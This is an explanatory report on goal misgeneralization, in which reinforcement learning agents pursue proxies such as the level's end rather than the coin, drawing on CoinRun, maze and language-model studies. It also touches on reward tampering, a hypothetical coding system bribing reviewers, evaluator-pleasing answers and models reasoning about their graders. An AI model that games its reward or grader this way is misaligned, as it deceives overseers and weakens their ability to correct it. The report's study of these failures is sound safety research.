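# Whether agents trained on correlational rewards learn causal goals or spurious proxies

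## What is the difference between the cause of a reward and a proxy for it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does rather than telling it which moves to make. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and AI companies use it to shape the behaviour of language models.

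Different aims can earn an agent the same reward throughout training, even if only one of them is what the designer wants the agent to bring about (the intended goal). A proxy for the intended goal is anything that accompanies it in training but may not accompany it elsewhere. After training, the agent may pursue either the intended goal or a proxy. Which one it pursues is partly a question about causes, because one feature of the situation produced the reward and others were only present at the time.

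In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version of CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and makes its way past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the attempt, and nothing else is rewarded. In every training level the coin is at the far right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent that heads for the coin behaves exactly like one that heads for the end of the level.

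### How reward shapes a policy

*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard description of such a task. At each step the world is in some state, which in CoinRun consists of the positions of the player, the obstacles, the enemies and the coin. The agent takes an action, such as a jump. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state, and the agent then receives a reward, usually 0. During training the agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In CoinRun the policy is a neural network that computes the action from the picture on the screen.

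The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. If γ is 0.99, a coin reached after 50 steps adds about 6 to the return from the start of the level, and one reached after 100 steps adds a little under 4, so training favours the quicker route.

Training increases the policy's return, but nobody writes a goal into the network. "Goal" describes how the policy behaves. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if it performs the corresponding task well there. This definition does not require the network to represent the goal or desire it. A policy can therefore be consistent with several goals at once, as it is in the training levels of CoinRun.

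Whether an agent can learn to tell the cause of a reward from a proxy depends largely on the training distribution, which is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often it meets each. In CoinRun, a program generates levels with varied layouts, so the agent can't rely on a memorized route and becomes a skilled player. But the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so varying the layout doesn't help the agent learn whether the reward comes from getting the coin or from reaching the end.

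### Correlation, causes and interventions

Two things are correlated when knowing about one helps predict the other. For example, a barometer's needle drops before a storm. Low air pressure causes both the drop and the storm, so the needle predicts the storm without causing it. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and two features are confounded when they vary together in the data so that nobody can tell their effects apart.

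A causal graph shows such facts with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graph for the barometer is a fork, with one arrow from pressure to the needle and another from pressure to the storm. Deng and colleagues use a chain, fruit → vitamin C → freedom from scurvy, in which fruit protects sailors only through the vitamin.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x regardless of its usual causes. Pushing the needle down with a finger is do(needle = low), and it does not change the chance of a storm. On the graph, the intervention removes every arrow that points into the needle.

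Observing a behavior and imposing it can give very different results, as in this invented example. A ship carries 100 men, half of them officers and half ordinary sailors. White bread has no effect on scurvy, but 40 of the officers eat it and only 10 of the sailors do. The officers also get fruit, so 10% of them fall ill, compared with 50% of the sailors, whether or not they eat bread. Among the 50 men who eat bread, 4 officers and 5 sailors fall ill, or 18%. Among the other 50, the rate is 42%, so bread appears to prevent scurvy. If everyone were ordered to eat bread, 5 officers and 25 sailors would fall ill, or 30%, the same rate as before the order. In symbols, P(ill | bread) is 0.18 and P(ill | do(bread)) is 0.30.

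### The empty row

In CoinRun, the level-building program is a common cause, like the air pressure, because it places both the wall and the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The table shows the reward each kind of agent receives, assuming it plays well enough to reach its target.

| | Agent goes to the end of the level | Agent goes to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin at the end** | 10 | 10 |
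| **Coin elsewhere** | 0, unless it runs into the coin on the way | 10 |

In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that pursues the coin (the intended goal) and one that pursues the end of the level (the proxy) make the same run and earn the same 10 points. The two goals lead to different behaviour and different reward only when the coin is elsewhere. No action in the game moves the coin, so somebody other than the agent has to change its position, an intervention written do(coin position = elsewhere). Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random after training, and their agents generally ran past it to the end.

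### Where a proxy can stand

Proxies are linked to the intended goal by different causal relationships, so they fail in different ways. The grouping below into three causal positions is new to this report, though other writers have described each position.

The end wall is a *companion* of the coin. A common cause puts the two together, but neither affects the other, so reaching the wall earns nothing when the coin is elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a more everyday hypothetical, in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A model that learns to score answers may then treat length as a sign of quality, and a system trained to get high scores from it will produce longer answers that are no better.

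Other proxies are a *means* to the goal. Langosco and colleagues built a second game, a maze in which the agent collects keys, uses one key to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines a means as an event that the agent can cause and that in turn raises the reward the agent observes. Collecting a key fits this definition only until the agent has enough keys to open every chest. In a maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, only the first five keys help. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest, and collecting keys was as good an aim as any.

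The keys are both a cause of reward and a proxy for it. Giving the agent an extra key in the training mazes would increase its reward. An agent can therefore discover a true cause of its reward and still be pursuing a proxy.

A proxy can also be an *effect* of the goal, or a measurement of it. When a person scores the agent's work, good work causes approval and approval causes reward. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system whose human reviewers click "merge" on code changes they find good enough. For a long time, the best way to get the click is to write useful code. A system that pursues the click itself will stop doing what its designers intended once it has another way to get it, and in the story it steals money to bribe the reviewers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation simulator" for a question-answering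 agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would approve, right or wrong.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the same problem in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once someone uses it to control events. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the extremal variant, the old relationship may no longer hold at extreme values of the measure. In the adversarial variant, other parties with their own goals may exploit the measure. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The paper's example is a teacher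 who changes the grades, which does nothing for learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it.

The altered grades correspond closely to the merge button, and padding an answer is much the same mistake. The keys example fits the causal variant badly, because keys do open chests. The error is to assume that more keys still help when there are no chests left to open, which is closer to the extremal variant. CoinRun hardly fits Goodhart's law at all, because running to the right doesn't weaken the link between the coin and the end of the level. The link breaks because someone builds levels with the coin elsewhere.

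### Two senses of "causal goal"

A reward can have several causes in sequence, so tracing it back to its cause means deciding where to stop. The coin triggers the reward through at least one more step, a piece of code that registers the contact and issues the number 10. Everitt and colleagues stress that this code typically runs on a nearby computer, so a capable enough agent might physically interfere with it. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. They cite a 1954 experiment that shows the difference, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat.

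"Causal goal" can thus mean a goal aimed at the feature of the task that triggers the reward, or one aimed at the reward signal, which is the nearest cause of what training responds to. The feature and the signal occur together throughout ordinary training, as the coin and the wall do. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an idealized agent that learns about its goal from observation can never resolve this ambiguity. The agent may conclude that its designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that. Better causal inference would not help, because the conclusion is a valid interpretation of the evidence.

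A network that plays CoinRun from pixels presumably can't aim at the reward itself, because it has no notion of the computer it runs on. A language model might. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that aims at the reward will satisfy those too and outscore an agent that aims only to pass the correct ones, so training favours the first. There is some evidence that language models attend to the reward signal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites work in which several frontier models, partway through training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward, with no special prompting. A model can reason about a grader without pursuing its approval for its own sake, but the CoinRun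 agent can't reason about a grader at all.

From here on, "causal goal" means a goal aimed at what causes the reward, such as the coin in CoinRun, rather than at the reward value of 10. A causal goal is also the intended goal if the designer attached the reward to the right feature. This is true by construction in CoinRun, but it is an assumption when the reward comes from a human judge or a set of tests.

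### Failures of other kinds

Suppose the designer of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end, assuming the coin would always be there. An agent that ran past a displaced coin to the end would receive the full reward, and the fault would lie in the reward. Researchers call this reward misspecification, or specification gaming when an agent exploits it. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but in a new situation the agent competently pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues offer a quick test, which is whether the unwanted behaviour scores highly on the training reward, as it does when the reward is misspecified, or poorly, as it does when the agent misgeneralizes.

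An agent can also score poorly because it is incompetent, not because it has the wrong goal, as when it falls into the first pit of an unfamiliar level. To exclude such cases, Shah and colleagues require the agent to have the abilities it would need to pursue the intended goal in the new situation. They count an ability as present if a little further tuning would bring it out. The distinction matters because a remedy can affect the two problems differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving an agent that plans ahead a better model of the world should make it less clumsy, but if its goal is wrong, it will then pursue that goal more competently.

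Outside toy games, it can be hard to tell a bad reward from a misgeneralized goal. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that learned from human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. This would be goal misgeneralization if the model had trained mostly on innocent questions, where an informative answer was always a good one, and kept giving informative answers when its designers wanted restraint. But the people who judged its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the feedback itself would have been wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the judges had disagreed with each other, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

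## What do agents learn when a proxy pays as well as the goal?

In a game, the experimenter writes the reward, which removes the kind of doubt that surrounds InstructGPT's reward. Langosco and colleagues built four games in which pursuing a proxy worked as well as pursuing the goal throughout training, then changed each game so that this was no longer true. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The results held across several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights.

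### Four games with a planted proxy

The CoinRun agents that ran past the displaced coin could still dodge enemies and clear obstacles. Some agents picked up the coin on the way, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one, which suggests that the coin influenced them somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds and a different training algorithm, and their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so its influence was weak at best.

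In the second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When it appeared somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner instead.

Langosco and colleagues then made the proxy imperfect by training new agents with the cheese at a random place in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But to the experimenters' surprise, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers an explanation based on distinguishing cases, which are situations where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour and different reward. If such cases are rare in training, an agent that heads for the corner is still close to optimal, so correcting it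 would add little reward.

In another version of the maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent couldn't rely on position. The test mazes held a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent had to choose between the old colour and the old shape. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the path to it. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted, because nothing in training showed whether the target was "the yellow thing" or "the line".

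In Keys and Chests, a game that rewards only opening chests, the training mazes had more chests than keys. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still pursued keys as if collecting them were the goal. It went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward and so lowered its return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory, a display in the corner of the screen.

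*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which rewarding a means even slightly, as if it were an end, leads to very poor performance as measured by the true reward. The reward function in that example is faulty, however, whereas the one in Keys and Chests was correct.

### Shields, guides and a needless question

Lengthening an episode can separate a proxy from a goal, as moving an object can. In a grid game built by Shah and colleagues, the agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, with monsters present almost throughout. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed every monster early on, after which shields had no use. They kept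 collecting shields anyway, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

Here the agents' own success created the new situation. The training data also held more information than in CoinRun, because the agents received points for the apples they ate and never for shields. That wasn't enough to correct them, since an agent that always favoured shields did well in a short episode. But their behaviour fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were near.

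Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that other researchers had built. It moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with each attempt. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its inputs included the rewards and penalties it had just received, so it could have detected the mistake. The agent earned nothing for following, but it was also trained to predict where its partner was, which may have contributed by making the network track the partner for a purpose other than reward.

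Their example with a language model involves no reinforcement learning. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, received a prompt with ten sample dialogues about evaluating sums such as x + y − 3. In each sample, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher also handled one or three unknowns well. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" before answering 8. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but the samples were equally consistent with always asking at least one question.

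### Colour, shape and luck

The choice of the yellow gem looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated where it came from in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that the game shrinks each image before the network receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent may sometimes have gone to the gem because it could see nothing else. They therefore redrew the objects and used a small maze with no dead ends. A training run now took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes.

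One hundred agents were trained to find a yellow line, with only the random seed changed between runs. When offered a red line or a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, as before, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents chose it and others still chose the gem. The same training procedure had produced some agents that seemed to choose by shape and others by colour.

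The way a computer stores a picture largely explains this behavior. The network receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green, so the network can learn to find a yellow line in the red grid, the green grid or both. On a plain black background, a red line does not appear in the green grid. An agent that relies on that grid will go to the yellow gem, so it appears to prefer yellow. If the line is green instead, the same agent can see both objects and may well choose the line.

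Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by giving agents a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line. The colour grid therefore explains much of these choices, but something else also contributes. Out of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one reached its targets efficiently while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line.

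The seed made little difference to most agents when the alternative to the gem was red, but a large difference when it was green. The seed set both the starting weights and the training levels, so either could be responsible for the variation.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite result. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in a maze, then offered them pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes they hadn't seen in training. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Each agent had only one seed, although the many combinations of colour and shape partly make up for that. So neither colour nor shape consistently has more influence, even among similar networks in similar mazes. The agents' choices were still predictable from a single score that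 Brown and Young gave each object for each agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

### Why the proxy is often easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a proxy instead of the goal when the proxy is easier to learn. They suggested that the proxy might rely on simpler features, or on features favoured by the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The proxy might also be denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often than the goal.

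Simplicity has the most evidence behind it, much of it from programs that classify images or text. As *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) recounts, McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another by cues such as shared words. The next year Geirhos and colleagues named such behaviour "shortcut learning", and Harshay Shah and colleagues traced it to simplicity bias, a tendency of neural networks to settle on the simplest rule that fits the training data. (Harshay Shah is not the Shah of the goal misgeneralization paper.)

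*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In its experiments, networks sometimes relied on a more available feature even when another was more predictive. The later *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) still explains shortcuts by both properties. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin and the end of the level predict the reward equally well, so which one the agent learns to pursue depends on their availability.

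Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put the trade-off into a formula. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible. A rule p then has a total cost of

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits that the rule's errors add per example. A learner switches from a simple proxy to a more complex but more accurate rule when

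N = (L(goal) − L(proxy)) / (D(proxy) − D(goal)).

In a hypothetical example, the goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and the proxy takes 200. If the proxy wastes 0.1 bits per example and the goal wastes none, the agent switches from the proxy to the goal at 8,000 examples. If the proxy wastes only 0.01 bits per example, the agent switches at 80,000. If the proxy never errs, it wastes no bits and the agent never switches.

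To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, with the digit's colour as an imperfect clue. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit's shape when they had more. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This was supervised learning, in which the network receives the right answer for every example, so applying the formula to a game is an extrapolation. If the formula applies to games, it explains why training on 100,000 levels of CoinRun didn't help, since the proxy matched the goal in all of them.

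Networks can also favor the intended rule when it is simpler to learn. In another of their experiments, the unreliable clue was a set of watermarks, which predicted the answer better than the digit did but took more data to learn. The networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that reinforcement learning should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, where regret is the shortfall between a policy's return and the best possible return. They trained an agent on a grid where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for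 the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only after that did it learn to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the measured complexity of the policy rose. The agent moved beyond the corner rule because the cheese was often elsewhere. If the cheese had always been in the corner, the agent would presumably have had no incentive to learn a different rule.

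The case for density is weaker. Langosco and colleagues suggest it as one reason why their agent learned to collect keys, but they did not vary how common keys were while holding everything else fixed. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent can never open more chests than it has picked up keys, and early in training it will pick up keys that it never uses. Keys were also scarce in the training mazes, while chests were plentiful. An agent that looked for keys would therefore soon come across a chest to open, which could explain the result without density.

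### A head start

A network's inductive bias includes any tendencies it happens to have before training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about an idealized learner that chooses among a fixed set of policies, each with some probability. Training raises the probability of the policies that get the highest reward. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that was more likely at the start gains probability faster, and the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps growing.

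Training can reinforce a policy only after the learner tries it. Let wᵢ be the probability of policy i, rᵢ its average reward, and R the average reward over all the policies. The learner has a score for policy i that determines wᵢ, and training changes this score at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R). If two policies have the same reward, the score of the more probable one changes faster.

Suppose an untrained agent heads for the end of the level 20% of the time, heads for the coin 10% of the time, and otherwise wanders. Reaching either goal earns a reward of 10, and wandering earns 0. Under these equations, by the time wandering has fallen to 1%, the agent heads for the end about 92% of the time and for the coin about 7%. The ratio has grown from 2:1 to 14:1, although both goals earn the same reward. Real networks change their policies during training instead of choosing among fixed ones, so the numbers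 are only illustrative. But the mechanism would help explain why a difference in starting weights can matter so much in the colour experiments.

Earlier training can also favour one feature over another. Brown and Young trained some agents to find one object and then retrained them on another. The agents remained drawn to features of their first target even when the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued the new target's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. The old feature already led them to the reward, so they had little to gain from learning another.

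### Proxies that nobody planted

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization. The experiment shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does, because Langosco and colleagues put the proxy there on purpose. Shah and colleagues say the same of many of their own examples.

Unplanned correlations are common in games. In the Atari game Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position reveals the ball's height, and earlier work had found that trained agents rely on it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made a version in which the opponent stands still whenever the ball approaches the agent. This change lowers the agents' scores, though it should not affect a player who watches the ball. Blüml and colleagues then altered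 15 Atari games, mostly to make them easier. Human players improved on 13 of them, while agents trained with IMPALA, the most robust of the standard methods, lost more than half their performance on 10.

These agents had learned to depend on things the games' designers never meant as clues, which is not quite the same as learning the wrong goal. A Pong agent that misjudges the ball misses it, whereas the CoinRun agent plays skilfully but goes to the wrong place. The Atari results are therefore better evidence that agents pick up accidental correlations than that those correlations become goals.

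The networks in the coin and maze games were also small and began with no knowledge of the world. Brown and Young's had 4.8 million parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion. A person who sees a coin in a video game guesses that it should be collected, but a network trained only on CoinRun has no basis for that guess. A large language model might make it, because its training text includes a lot about coins and games.

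But prior knowledge can also introduce proxies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that moved around a grid towards a goal stated in its prompt. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the grid instead held a useless object that looked like a goal, the object still affected the model's behaviour. The paper conjectures that the model had learned associations in training, such as that keys mean progress in a game, and did not always set them aside for the goal it had been given.

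## How can one tell which goal an agent has learned?

The simplest test is to put the agent in a situation where the candidate goals would lead to different behavior and watch what it does. Moving the coin is one such test. An agent that can see and reach the coin but runs past it is not pursuing the coin.

Testing an agent where the intended goal and a proxy call for different behavior is better for ruling goals out than for identifying the one the agent learned. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin might be moving right or heading for the end wall, or, as Langosco and colleagues suggest, for any tall wall that faces left. Researchers need more test cases to distinguish these goals, and they may leave the actual goal untested if none of them thinks of it.

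Brown and Young reduced this problem by running many comparisons instead of one. They took 24 objects, in six shapes and four colours, and watched each agent for 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. Under their scoring, an agent chooses object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives A an 88% chance of being chosen. Training did not require the agents' choices to fit such a formula. The choices could have been circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The good fit therefore supports describing the agents as having preferences, but it doesn't explain those preferences. A high score for red objects could reflect a goal or which colour grid the network relies on, as in the experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek.

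### A goal or a fixed routine

An agent may also have no goal, only a routine that worked in training. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares how well two descriptions predict a system's behaviour. One describes it as a device, with a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and the other as an agent, with a function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

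Langosco and colleagues applied the method to paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The probability of a path τ, if an agent produced it, is

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × p(R),

where the sum runs over possible goals R. Each goal is to reach one particular square or to reach the reward wherever it is, and all are equally likely beforehand. A path is probable under a goal if most of its steps lead there, with some allowance for random errors. The devices are fixed tables that give one move for each kind of square the system might be facing, such as an empty square or a wall. Averaging over all the tables gives p_device(τ). An agent misgeneralizes its goal, by this definition, if p_agent is the larger of the two and the agent earns little reward in the new situation.

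The experimenters wrote scripts to produce four kinds of path. For three of them, the probability that an agent had produced the path was above 99.9%: paths to the reward in its usual place, paths to the reward wherever it was, and paths to the usual place after the reward had moved. The fourth script imitated a system that has memorized one route. From an unfamiliar start, it wandered at random and followed the route only if it happened to reach it. For these paths, the probability was under 7%.

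The calculation thus separates a wrong goal from incompetence, at least on paths designed to show the difference. It can't distinguish between goals that predict the same behavior. While the reward stays in its usual square, each path has the same probability under "reach that square" as under "reach the reward", so Bayes' rule leaves the relative probability of the two goals unchanged. Langosco and colleagues also concede that it is hard to choose a sensible range of goals for a complex task, and that the computation soon becomes too large.

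### Two halves of one agent

The CoinRun agent has a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor (the policy), which chooses the moves. The actor learns from the critic's estimates during training, so one might expect both to have learned the same proxy.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. A map of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

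To test whether the actor was also aiming for the end wall, the experimenters built levels where the player could pass through it. An actor aiming for the wall should stop there, but the agent ran on through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's value estimate was highest just before it. So the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

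This makes it risky to speak of "the" goal of a trained agent. The critic forecasts reward, and in training the wall reliably indicated that 10 points were close. After training, the critic plays no part in choosing moves, so an engineer who inspected only its estimates would predict the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the correct values.

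### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals. A rat may press a lever to get food, or out of habit. *Predictive representations* (2024) traces some of the key evidence for this distinction to work by Adams and Dickinson in 1981, which used a method called outcome devaluation. The rat first learns that pressing the lever brings food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, such as by letting the rat eat its fill. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes classical experiments in which the experimenter instead pairs the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride.

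Finally the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces food, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing leads to something it now dislikes. A drop in pressing must therefore come from combining what it already knows about the lever and the food. A rat that presses to get the food should stop, and a rat that presses from habit should carry on.

Contingency degradation breaks the link between an action and its outcome without changing the outcome's value. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) applies it to a simulated agent. At first, "lever press" earns 1 point half the time and "leisure" always earns 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stops giving points while leisure still gives 0.1, and the agent has 750 trials to adjust. If it still presses the lever at the end, it is acting from habit. Varying the length of the first phase shows how much the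 habit strengthens with practice.

Neither test can be applied directly to CoinRun. The networks there have no memory, so only something on the screen could indicate to them that coins have lost their value. Teaching them that coins no longer bring reward would require more training, which would change the policy being studied.

Keys and Chests comes closer to a devaluation test, because the screen shows how many keys the agent already holds. The agent still pursues surplus keys, which rules out that it values keys only for opening chests. This behavior doesn't show whether the agent picks up keys out of habit or pursues them as an end.

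A language model can learn from its prompt that the rewards have changed. Suppose a model has learned to collect coins in a game, then reads that coins no longer earn points but a button does. If its goal is points, it should go to the button. If it keeps collecting coins, it may be acting out of habit, or coins may be its goal, which could be what the designer wanted. The psychologists' tests can therefore show whether behaviour depends on a particular outcome, but the experimenter still has to decide which outcome to change.

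A system could also pass a devaluation test without planning step by step. As *Predictive representations* points out, the early experiments changed only the value of the outcome. The system could store predictions of which situations follow which actions, then attach the new value to them. Changing the route to the outcome would be more revealing, because the stored predictions would then be wrong.

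### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for a goal in the network itself. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In the agent's training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5-by-5 region at the upper right. The researchers recorded the agent's choices in about 5,000 mazes, at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the upper-right corner.

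The agent went to the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. A simple statistical model with three distances as inputs predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps, although the mouse can't walk through walls. The agent seems to be drawn to cheese that is close by in the picture, and otherwise tends to head for the corner. The network had learned both the intended goal and the proxy, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

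About halfway through the network, the picture has become 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether these 11 channels affect the agent's choices, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' values with those from another. The swap changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Because the swap is an intervention, this result is evidence that the channels help cause the behaviour rather than merely accompany it.

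Mini and colleagues could even steer the mouse by setting a single number, out of 32,768, to 5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but they had trouble sending it far from its usual route to the upper right. Moving the actual cheese also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must track the cheese in other ways too. The channels they found belong to the intended goal. They did not locate the part of the network that sends the mouse to the corner, which someone checking for a misgeneralized goal would most want to find.

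*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* extends this kind of work to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model was distracted by a useless key in a grid with no door. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its inefficient moves were towards the key. Such moves could come from an attraction to keys or from confusion about the layout, and one can't tell which from behaviour alone.

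The study therefore used probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the upcoming moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this map. This helps to distinguish a mistaken map from a mistaken goal, but a probe can only show that information is present, and an intervention like the channel swap is needed to show that the network uses it.

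### How far behaviour can narrow the answer

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) conclude that an agent's choices in a new environment may be impossible to predict, even from unlimited data about its behaviour in training. This holds even if the agent always chooses what its internal causal model rates as best, and that model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in training.

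Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, here A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have it at a level that can be called level 1. The system then moves to patients who take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1, which is an intervention. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that agree perfectly about the training patients, and their equations give these recovery rates:

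| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| **Training patients, both models** | 40% | 60% |
| **Second drug, model 1** | 20% | 80% |
| **Second drug, model 2** | 80% | 40% |

A system with model 1 would choose B for the new patients and a system with model 2 would choose A, even though the two cannot be distinguished by their earlier behaviour.

The disagreement comes from the 60% of patients who were never at level 1 in training. Among the other 40%, treatment B cures everyone and treatment A cures half, which gives B a lead of 0.2 across the whole population. The unobserved 60% could add anything from −0.6 to +0.6, so B's true advantage lies between −0.4 and +0.8. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. This is easier when the new condition was common in training, because fewer patients' outcomes are unknown. Data from several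 environments also narrows the range. An observer who knows only that something about the patients has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any decision.

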